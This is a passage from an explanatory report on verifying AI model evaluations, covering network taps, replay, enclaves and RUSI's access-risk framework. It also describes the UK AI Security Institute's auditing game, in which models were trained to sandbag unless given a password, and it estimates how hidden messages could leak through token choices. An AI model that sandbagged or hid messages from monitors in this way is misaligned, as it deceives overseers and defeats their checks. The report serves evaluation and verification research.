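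Chips offer no such assurance. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any circuits. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and Cankaya says they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Each side still needs processors it trusts. Cankaya writes that making these secure enough for even one government's security agencies takes years and expensive factories, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's aim of installing the system within weeks or months. The proposed solution is to keep the trusted part small. In the sealed room, a simple trusted computer would send work to a fast, untrusted AI chip without giving it the recorded answer, so a rigged chip couldn't just return the expected result. At least three such systems, one each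 for the developer, the evaluator and a third party, would run separately and compare results.

The sealed room is the most dangerous part for the developer, because the evaluator's programmable machines handle the actual weights and conversations there. Even a few leaked bits could matter. A deliberate machine failure could leak one bit, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate. However, the room might hold as few as three racks, which are much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

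Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make the room unnecessary. Cankaya calculates from the published speed of zkLLM that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce proofs for about 11,000 answers a day from a model with 13 billion weights. If all the proofs passed, the evaluator could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's answers broke the rules. These figures assume one proof for each whole answer, not one for each token. Nobody has yet combined such proofs with an exact reproduction of a chip's rounding.

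### Earlier designs with network hardware

Harack and colleagues propose combining their neutral site with single-purpose hardware that commits to the traffic in the developer's data centre. They think such a scheme is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

Cankaya wants confidential data to stay in the developer's building, even when encrypted. This avoids theft in transit and a negotiation over which country should host an outside site, but it puts the evaluator's equipment on the developer's premises. A sealed room in every data centre would also create more places where secrets could leak. Cankaya leaves open whether several data centres should share a room.

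Baker and colleagues treat network taps as one of six layers of checks, so another layer might still catch a state that defeated the taps. Cankaya's design relies on the taps as its main source of evidence. Cankaya also proposes an extra check on the servers' memory, but the system would be seriously weakened if traffic could bypass the taps unnoticed.

Another 2026 proposal, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, uses cryptographic commitments to encrypted traffic and measures how well a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output. A better prediction leaves less room for hidden information in the output.

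### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

One of Cankaya's example treaty rules would forbid the use of an AI system, even inside the company, until it was on an approved list. To get on the list, a system might have to pass an agreed set of tests. The developer would commit to the system's weights and the software around them.

Replaying recorded traffic would connect a test score to the model in everyday use. Suppose the model that scored 12% on the biology questions is on the list. The evaluator picks random pieces of the traffic record, and the developer has to load the weights that produced those answers into the sealed room. The computers there hash the weights, compare the hash with the list and generate the answers again. If the developer had secretly used the model that scored 30% for some customers, it would have to hand over either weights that aren't on the list or listed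 weights that don't reproduce the recorded answers.

If the unlisted model produced 5% of the traffic, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of its answers.

Unlike tests from a customer account, the taps could also expose a model that only the company's staff use, if the staff's questions and the model's answers cross the monitored boundary. A secret model that worked entirely inside the boundary, for example by writing code for other machines in the same group, would leave less evidence until its results crossed the boundary.

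The record could also show which model answered a test over an API. The evaluator would ask its 500 questions as usual, then demand a replay of some of those answers along with a random sample of customers' answers. If the same weights reproduced both, the developer hadn't sent the test to a special model. This seems one of the most useful applications, because the evaluator could keep using the access it already has. The method wouldn't protect the questions, though, since the developer would store them in readable form.

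A matching model could still be set up to give dangerous biology answers only when the prompt includes a password. The evaluator has some chance of discovering this, because if anyone used the password over a monitored connection, the stored traffic would contain the password and the dangerous answer. Cankaya wants evaluators to be able to search old records with newer software, so a developer would have to guess what future software might detect. But if only a few people ever used the password, a random sample would probably miss their traffic.

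### Messages hidden in ordinary answers

A developer could also try to disguise the results of secret work as normal traffic and send them out through the taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap design that would make this harder.

Each packet of internet traffic carries labels that the sender can partly choose, such as a port number. A sender could use this choice to send one bit of information, for example by choosing port 5000 for "no" and 5001 for "yes". The proposed device replaces these labels with random numbers and sends the packets on a fixed schedule. It generates the random numbers by combining a number from each side. Both sides commit to their numbers before either reveals one, so neither can control the result.

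The answers themselves can carry much more hidden information. A replay that allows for rounding has to accept either of two nearly tied tokens, and the choice between them can encode part of a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips, each writing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. Replays therefore need to match exactly or almost exactly, even though a looser comparison would be enough to tell one model from another.

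### The cost of making work repeatable

A reader of the draft objected that exact repetition works only if every part of the software supports it, including code that chip makers keep secret, and that any update could break it. The reader thought this would slow honest work and push both honest and forbidden work onto unmonitored machines.

Cankaya replied that popular programs for running models already give identical results under fixed conditions. The developer would only have to record those conditions, such as the chip type, the software version and how the work was divided. During normal use, only the batch size keeps changing, and recording it takes a single number per step. The evaluator's computers could then imitate the original chip's rounding in software. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small model, but hasn't yet made the imitation efficient.

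The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, and Cankaya agrees that checking training is a different problem. A tap around a few hundred chips can capture the questions sent to a model and its answers, but a large training run may spread over a whole data centre and exchange far more data. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and testing finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

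### Secret data centres and guarded buildings

Another reader pointed out that the system fails if a government and its companies can build data centres that the evaluator doesn't know about. In the forum version of the paper, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya agrees that this is very important but treats it as outside the paper's scope, and expects the solutions to be more political than technical. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it means the taps can only show what the monitored machines did and can't rule out a stronger model elsewhere.

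Those machines also need guarding, much as a neutral site would. Even the power lines could carry signals past the taps. Cankaya recommends filters and jammers, but the best available filters are made in small numbers, and workers assemble and test them mostly by hand.

Cankaya argues that the guarding doesn't have to be perfect, because a state cheating in secret has to avoid detection every time. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one of 30 attempts is about 96%. Cankaya also thinks that limiting secret signals to less than a few kilobits a second is much more achievable than stopping them completely. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a 300-word answer from a secret model would take only about 15 seconds. The limit therefore protects against the theft of weights much better than against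 secret use. Cankaya lists how much secret use would matter as an open question.

Deterrence also depends on what happens after an alarm. If one honest record in 1,000 failed its check, an evaluator making 3,000 checks a day would get three false alarms daily, and a cheat could blame a real violation on another malfunction. Cankaya says the two sides must test the system to learn what typical false alarms look like and must agree on how to investigate them, but hasn't worked out a procedure. False alarms are less of a problem when checking a model's hash against a list than when judging whether a conversation broke the rules, because a hash is either on the list or not.

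### Stored conversations

The developer has to keep a readable copy of what customers wrote and what the model answered. It could recalculate some answers instead of storing them, but it would still need the questions. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips would produce at most about 1,260 petabytes of data a year. At early 2026 prices, the hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Packaging the data more efficiently could reduce the amount by several orders of magnitude.

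Privacy is a bigger problem than storage. To protect it, the paper proposes that only hashes and short verdicts leave the building, and that the evaluator's computers read only a sample, inside the sealed room. If each hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the evaluator could still read the conversations by hashing every possible token in advance and looking for matches. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together.

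These measures protect customers from the evaluator, but not from a thief who breaks into the developer's storage or a court that orders the developer to hand over its records. Storing the conversations would also conflict with promises to delete data, such as the one ARC Prize requires from developers. The agreement would set how long the developer keeps the data. A short period would be safer for customers but would limit the search of old records that Cankaya considers important. A sensible compromise might be to check and delete most records within days and keep a small random sample for longer.

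### Simulations and component tests

Nobody has built the complete system, and the tap designed by Cankaya and colleagues exists so far only as a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single fibre at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits, about 2,600 times as much. Existing equipment does several of the individual tasks at such speeds. The German stock exchange, for example, used 60 devices to copy and time its network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months, and the parts to cost less than the engineers' time.

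Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Taps on a data centre's internal connections would cost more than taps at its outer boundary, because those connections carry far more data. Cankaya's working paper, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates the cost of the outer taps by assuming that total traffic is no more than about 100 times the traffic from customers' questions and answers, but lists the real make-up of that traffic as an open question.

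A developer might keep a secret model in a server's memory between checks. To guard against this, the evaluator can ask the server to fill its memory with numbers calculated from a random starting value, then request the numbers at random locations, leaving too little time to recalculate them. If the server answers correctly, its memory has almost no room left for anything else. Engineers have tested this supporting part of the method on real machines.

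samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, reports tests of this by the engineering company Amodo Design. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the method overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory, as well as an attached drive. From measurements on a server with NVIDIA H200 chips, samdorey estimates that a newer GB200 unit would take about 43 minutes without its disks and could take over 24 hours with them. A secret model could sit on a disk just as well as in faster memory, so the evaluator would need the longer wipe unless the developer kept its disks in a separate, monitored part of the building.

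## How the arrangements compare on accuracy, privacy and security

Traffic taps could show which model a developer uses every day, but the developer would have to store its customers' conversations. The other arrangements involve similar trade-offs. The table compares the arrangements for a test like the 500 biology questions, with an ordinary test over the developer's API as a baseline. The entries for the Gemini pilot and METR's work describe what happened. Those for code inspection apply Britain's experience with Huawei to AI, and the rest describe proposals and small experiments.

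| Arrangement | Evidence that the right model was tested | Developer secrets exposed | Evaluator secrets exposed | User data exposed | Depth of testing | Who must still be trusted | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API test | Developer's word | Almost none | All the questions | None | Low | Developer | Routine |
| Neutral data centre | Commitments from the developer's inspected machines | Whole model, inside the site | Questions, inside the site | None for a fixed test | High in principle | Guards, host country, chip makers | Proposal |
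| Gemini enclave pilot | Developer supplied the weights; no comparison with the public service | Answers only | None, if the enclave holds | None | Low: fixed prompts | Google, Intel, NVIDIA | Piloted |
| Code inspection | Matching builds, and hashes of weights on live servers | All the code inspectors read | Some inspection methods | Possibly, on live servers | High for code, low for weights | Inspectors, build tools | Used for telecoms, not yet for AI |
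| METR's work inside AI companies | Mostly the developer's word, plus what evaluators notice | Research methods, unreleased models | Tests run on the developer's systems | Possibly, in internal records | High | Evaluators and developer | In use, by invitation |
| Re-running answers | Committed weights reproduce the answers | Weights, to a trusted machine | All the questions | Only if the sample includes customers' requests | No deeper than the original test | Trusted machine | Shown on open models |
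| Re-running training | Training history ends in the tested weights | Data, code and checkpoints | None | Personal data in the training set | Can help explain a score | Trusted machines | Shown on small models and fine-tuning |
| Taps and replay | Replayed traffic from everyday use | Weights, in a sealed room | Questions sent over the API | Stored conversations | Can search old records | Guards, fibre splitters | Simulation and component tests |

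Of the arrangements tried on an AI company's own model, the Gemini pilot protected both sides' secrets best, but it gave only weak evidence that the tested model was the one customers use. To get better evidence, someone has to examine the machines that run the model for customers, which hold the developer's most valuable secrets and its customers' conversations.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a way to study user data without reading it. In 2023 the French video platform Dailymotion put records of its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers invented records to write their code against. After reviewing the code, Dailymotion let it run on the real data. The researchers learned that the site did not disproportionately recommend highly suggestive videos, but they never saw the real records.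 A regulator could use the same method to count how often an AI model gave customers dangerous answers about viruses. This would protect customers' privacy well, but the regulator would still have to check that the company had supplied genuine records.

### RUSI's security framework

In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published a framework for judging how dangerous each kind of access is. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and on discussions with 39 experts in all. Google supported the work. The framework covers testing of closed models by outside companies or independent researchers, but not by government regulators or law enforcement.

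It has seven categories of risk:

- **Model theft:** copying the weights, or training an imitation on the model's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** learning enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** altering the model, for example by adding a back door.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** getting round the safeguards without altering the model.
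- **Accidental exposure:** leaking sensitive material by mistake. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.
- **Credential compromise:** stealing an evaluator's password or access key, as happened to METR in March 2026.
- **Access persistence:** using an evaluator's access after it should have ended.

RUSI treats "weaponisation", the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the other seven.

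RUSI's summary refers to six types of access. The detailed tables match that number if reading and changing a model's internals count as one type. The others are asking the model questions, seeing the system's configuration, seeing training and evaluation data, using the model's tools and surrounding software, and reaching the computers it runs on. Hurel and colleagues rate each combination of access and risk. "High" means the attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. They call the ratings indicative and expect them to change.

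Changing a model's internals is rated the most dangerous type of access, with high risks of manipulation, jailbreaks and access persistence. Reading the internals is rated high-risk for theft and accidental exposure. Asking the model questions is rated one of the safest types overall, but its risk is still high for jailbreaks. Its theft risk is medium, because anyone who collects enough answers can train an imitation.

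The recommended controls are technical, procedural or contractual. To prevent theft, for example, RUSI recommends enclaves, rooms from which nobody can export data, security screening of staff, and a duty to destroy data afterwards. It also recommends hardware security keys and prompt reporting of breaches to protect against stolen credentials, and credentials that expire automatically to prevent lingering access. Developers alone are responsible for all the technical controls, and they share responsibility for most of the others with evaluators. The table of controls has no entry for model manipulation. The nearest measure, fine-tuning in an isolated environment, is listed under jailbreaks.

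The middle column of the next table gives RUSI's rating for the type of access closest to each arrangement, because RUSI did not rate the seven arrangements themselves. The last column is an inference from how each arrangement works.

| Arrangement | RUSI's rating for the closest type of access | Inference about the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral data centre | Reading internals: high for theft and accidental exposure | Guards and double encryption reduce both risks, but one altered chip could bring them back |
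| Gemini enclave pilot | Asking questions: high for jailbreaks, medium for theft | Little extra risk for Google, since customers can ask questions too |
| Code inspection | Training data and methods: high for capability reconstruction | High if inspectors read training code; theft is less likely if they only hash the weights |
| METR's work inside AI companies | Training data and methods: high for capability reconstruction | Remembered methods are the main risk, and long stays make expiring credentials important |
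| Re-running answers | Reading internals: high for theft | High unless the trusted machine is well guarded, because it holds the whole model |
| Re-running training | Training data and methods: high for capability reconstruction and accidental exposure | Probably the worst of the seven for reconstruction, because the machines receive data, code and checkpoints |
| Taps and replay | Computing infrastructure: high for credential compromise and access persistence | Permanent equipment makes lasting access part of the design |

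These ratings are a poor guide to disputes between states, because RUSI was considering evaluators who sign contracts, and a contract clause requiring data to be destroyed will not restrain an intelligence service.

The framework also describes risk almost entirely from the developer's point of view. None of its seven categories covers a developer copying the evaluator's questions, and some of its controls would make copying easier. For instance, RUSI recommends logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing the pattern of their queries, and a developer that did this thoroughly would see the whole test.

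### The case for protecting both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside evaluation has to protect the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Evaluators need things that developers want to keep private, such as a version of the model without safeguards, its internal activity, and details of how the developer trained it.
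2. Evaluators have secrets of their own. A developer that knows the questions or the scoring method can prepare for them.
3. Developers want assurance that evaluators are keeping to the agreed limits and handling secrets safely. The obvious way to get it is to watch them work, which may reveal the questions.
4. If evaluators get too little information, or cannot be sure that nobody has interfered with the test, the result is unreliable.
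5. Effective evaluation therefore has to meet both sides' needs without exposing either side's secrets.

They also put the conflict in symbols. Let *P* stand for what a party wants to keep private and *R* for what it requires from the other, with D for developer and E for evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

*P*(D) ∩ *R*(E) ≠ ∅ and *P*(E) ∩ *R*(D) ≠ ∅

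In the biology test, the first overlap might contain the model's internal activity. The second might contain the 500 questions, if the developer insists on checking that the evaluator asks only about biology.

Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen as evidence for the second premise. Some of its cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. Outside the test, the software weakened the emission controls. An AI developer could cheat more easily, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the model itself. Test questions can also leak unintentionally. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined.

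Current practice is far from what the conclusion calls for, because testing through an API reveals the evaluator's questions to the developer, and developers can refuse an evaluator's terms. Bucknall and colleagues add that a badly written law could reverse this imbalance by forcing developers to give access that endangers their models.

The fourth premise is the most debatable, because some useful evaluations don't need secrecy on both sides. An evaluator looking for honest mistakes can learn a lot from questions the developer has already seen. Secrecy matters much more when the developer has a reason to cheat or when the questions are themselves dangerous.

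The most serious objection is that nobody can check the quality of a secret test. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 100 of the 500 biology questions. A model that answers 30% of the questions correctly would score about 24%, and neither the developer nor the public could find out why. Bucknall and colleagues find the argument for openness compelling, but reply that secrecy can be a matter of degree. An independent body could accredit good evaluators, and tests on less sensitive subjects could be more open. The evaluator could also publish a hash of its questions before the test and release the questions once it stops using them. These replies seem good enough for most subjects. For dangerous biology, the questions may never be safe to publish, so outside experts would have to review them in private.

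Another objection is that developers know their models best and could help evaluators test them. After ARC (now METR) tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about ARC's approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that developers could give evaluators more information instead of watching what they do. Evaluators might waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but they would remain more independent.

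### Weak elicitation

Even with the right model, secret questions and secure machines, a test can give a misleading score if the evaluator doesn't bring out the model's best performance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that this failure, called poor elicitation, can lead evaluators to seriously misestimate what a model can do. The network has ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union.

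Suppose a model scores 12% on biology questions when the evaluator simply asks them, 22% when it can reason before answering, and 30% when it first sees a few worked examples. All three scores are genuine, but a regulator who hears only the first will underestimate the danger. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that, to find a model's upper limit, evaluators may need to adjust their prompts over several runs, for example to reduce refusals, and should record what they changed and why.

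Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability. If an evaluator tries 50 prompts on the same questions and reports the best score, that score will be partly due to luck. The evaluator can avoid this by using one set of questions to choose the prompt and another to measure the score.

Evaluators can make repeated adjustments most easily when they work inside a company. Doing so is slower in an enclave and impossible when they re-run recorded answers.

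### The auditing game

Sandbagging is a harder problem, because the model has learned to do badly. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well evaluators can detect it by setting two of its own teams against each other (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

A red team prepared five models for the main game. It trained two of them, code-named Cedar and Oak, to sandbag by imitating a much weaker model unless the input contained a password. Cedar did badly on many kinds of task, while Oak did badly only on hacking challenges. Oak's password was the formatting of the list of tools. It performed at full ability when the list was indented with two spaces and underperformed with the usual four.

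The other three models were harmless, but the red team made them look suspicious. One used too many double negatives and another switched between languages. The third was a copy of a small public model, padded with layers that did nothing so that it performed poorly for its size.

A blue team of three or four people then had to find the sandbaggers. In the first phase, it had 160 working hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models, and it classified two correctly.

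| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading answers | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and raised many false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Raised scores of harmless models about as much as those of sandbaggers |
| Deception probes | Correctly pointed to Cedar, but double negatives also set them off |
| Training the model not to refuse | No effect on the sandbaggers |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but also improved some harmless models |

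The probes were simple programs trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements using the model's internal activity. They were probably the best method in the first phase, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Training on a single correct answer was the most useful method overall. The blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one successful solution written by a stronger model, then retested it. Cedar's scores rose sharply on the tests where it had been holding back, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 when they used the password, so some of the improvement may have been new skill rather than hidden skill.

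The method is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it, because harmless models can improve too. One gained ten points on difficult science questions. This limitation matters less to a regulator who mainly wants to know what a model can do. If the biology score rose from 12% to 30% after training on one answer, the regulator would have good reason to treat the model as dangerous, whether or not it had been sandbagging. The AI Security Institute still considers detection important, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

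The game included only two sandbaggers, made from the same base model, and one blue team, so its results don't show how often these methods would work in general. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with passwords may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. But the red team directly trained its models to deceive evaluators, as a dishonest developer would. For that case, the evidence against relying on questions and answers alone seems fairly strong.

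Evaluators therefore need permission to train a copy of the model, and enough time to do so for every important test. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that outside testers often don't get this access. Pour Demain's enclave design, which Tinfoil (2026) helped develop, would support probes, but training would be harder to arrange.

Training a model means changing its internals, which RUSI rates as the most dangerous kind of access. The danger is much smaller if evaluators work on a copy inside an enclave or a guarded site and delete it afterwards, since nothing they do to the copy can affect customers. Someone might still steal a copy whose safeguards had been trained away.

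### Four ways to report 12%

In the biology example, the developer could reach its false score of 12% in at least four ways.

A developer could run the right model, get a score of 30% and report 12%. A neutral data centre or an enclave would catch this because the test would run there, so the result wouldn't depend on the developer's report. A METR-style team would also catch it if it could run the test itself. Re-running 20 of the recorded answers would almost certainly expose the lie, and so would replaying the test from a record made by network taps. An inspector reading code might find a rigged scoring script, but would have to watch the test to catch a figure typed in by hand. Checking the training history wouldn't help, since it doesn't include the model's test answers.

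The developer could test a weaker model than the one it sells. The Gemini-style enclave would then produce an accurate score of 12% for the wrong model, and re-running the answers would confirm that score. The neutral data centre would reveal the substitution if the weights didn't match the commitments from the developer's ordinary machines. Inspectors could hash the weights on live servers, and taps could show that a different model was answering customers. A training check would reveal the substitution if every model on sale needed a verified history, because the developer would also have to declare the stronger model's history. Evaluators working in the company's offices might notice that the staff used a better model, but they could easily miss it.

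The developer could also sell the weaker model and keep the stronger one for its own staff. Most of the arrangements would miss this. Taps would catch it only if the stronger model's answers crossed the monitored boundary. A full account of the developer's computing could reveal a training run that doesn't match any declared model, and a resident team might hear about the stronger model from colleagues.

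Finally, the developer could train the real model to hide its knowledge until it receives a password. The model would pass every identity check, and re-running the answers would reproduce the 12%. The evaluator would have the best chance of finding the hidden knowledge by training a copy of the model on a correct answer, which a neutral data centre, a suitable enclave or a resident team could allow. Inspectors or a training check might find the examples that taught the model to hide what it knew. Taps would help only if somebody had used the password and the evaluator found that conversation.

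### A combination for a domestic regulator

A government checking a company in its own country can use the law to get into the building. It is also less likely than a foreign rival to want the company's weights, although its staff could still leak them. It could run the test in an enclave and use inspections to show what the company is really running.

The enclave would protect the questions, which an ordinary API test exposes. A company with no stake in the result should own the server, and the regulator should check the attestation without relying on the developer. These conditions would avoid the weaknesses of the Gemini pilot. The regulator would ask its 500 questions and adjust its prompts. It would then train a copy of the model on the correct answer to one question and repeat the test on the other 499. Adjusting the prompts and training the copy would make weak elicitation and sandbagging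 less likely to hide a dangerous ability.

The enclave can't show that customers use the same model that was evaluated. Inspectors would check this by hashing the weights on live servers and comparing the software there with the code they had read.

The regulator could look for undeclared models by comparing the company's computing records with its list of training runs and by interviewing staff in private. It could also re-run a small sample of the company's other published results. This would take few resources and would discourage false reporting on the many tests that the regulator has no time to repeat in full.

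The combination depends on legal powers that most regulators don't yet have. Beers and Toner point out that every use of OpenMined's software up to then had let the model's owner reject any research question, and they suggest legislation for important studies that owners would rather refuse. A company should be able to object that a test is unsafe, but not to veto it because it expects a bad result.

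The regulator would also become an attractive target for thieves. RUSI's advice on expiring credentials, hardware keys and reporting breaches would also suit a government office, although its framework doesn't cover regulators. Stolen weights would be a much worse loss than stolen test questions, which the regulator could replace, so it would be sensible to keep the model in the enclave only during tests.

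### A combination for rival states

Rival states cannot rely on each other's courts, and an enclave is a weak defence against an intelligence service with access to the chips. The states could instead combine chip tracking, network taps and a small computing site that they guard together.

Chip tracking would address the largest gap in the taps, which can't monitor undeclared data centres. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden buildings, because a state could spread a training run over many small sites that would be hard to find, whereas only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to check that they stay there. This needs no new technology, but it would miss chips a state had hidden before the count began.

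The taps would show whether the model in everyday use on the declared chips is the one that passed the tests. The replays would run at the jointly guarded site, which could also host tests with secret questions, including tests that train a copy of the model to look for hidden abilities. Each side would use its own computers there, so neither would have to trust the other's chips.

Taps monitor training poorly, so the two sides could limit the connections between groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry questions and answers, but not the huge updates that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors could then concentrate on the few places that still had fast connections throughout, and re-run parts of the training there. The limits would probably require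 only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors could enforce them without reading any code.

Interviews and whistleblower protections might reveal hidden chips or a secret project that the equipment missed, but neither government should rely on them.

The two governments could begin with chip counts and cameras while engineers build taps that work at full speed. Meanwhile, each would have fairly good evidence of how much computing power the other had declared, but little evidence of which models it was running.
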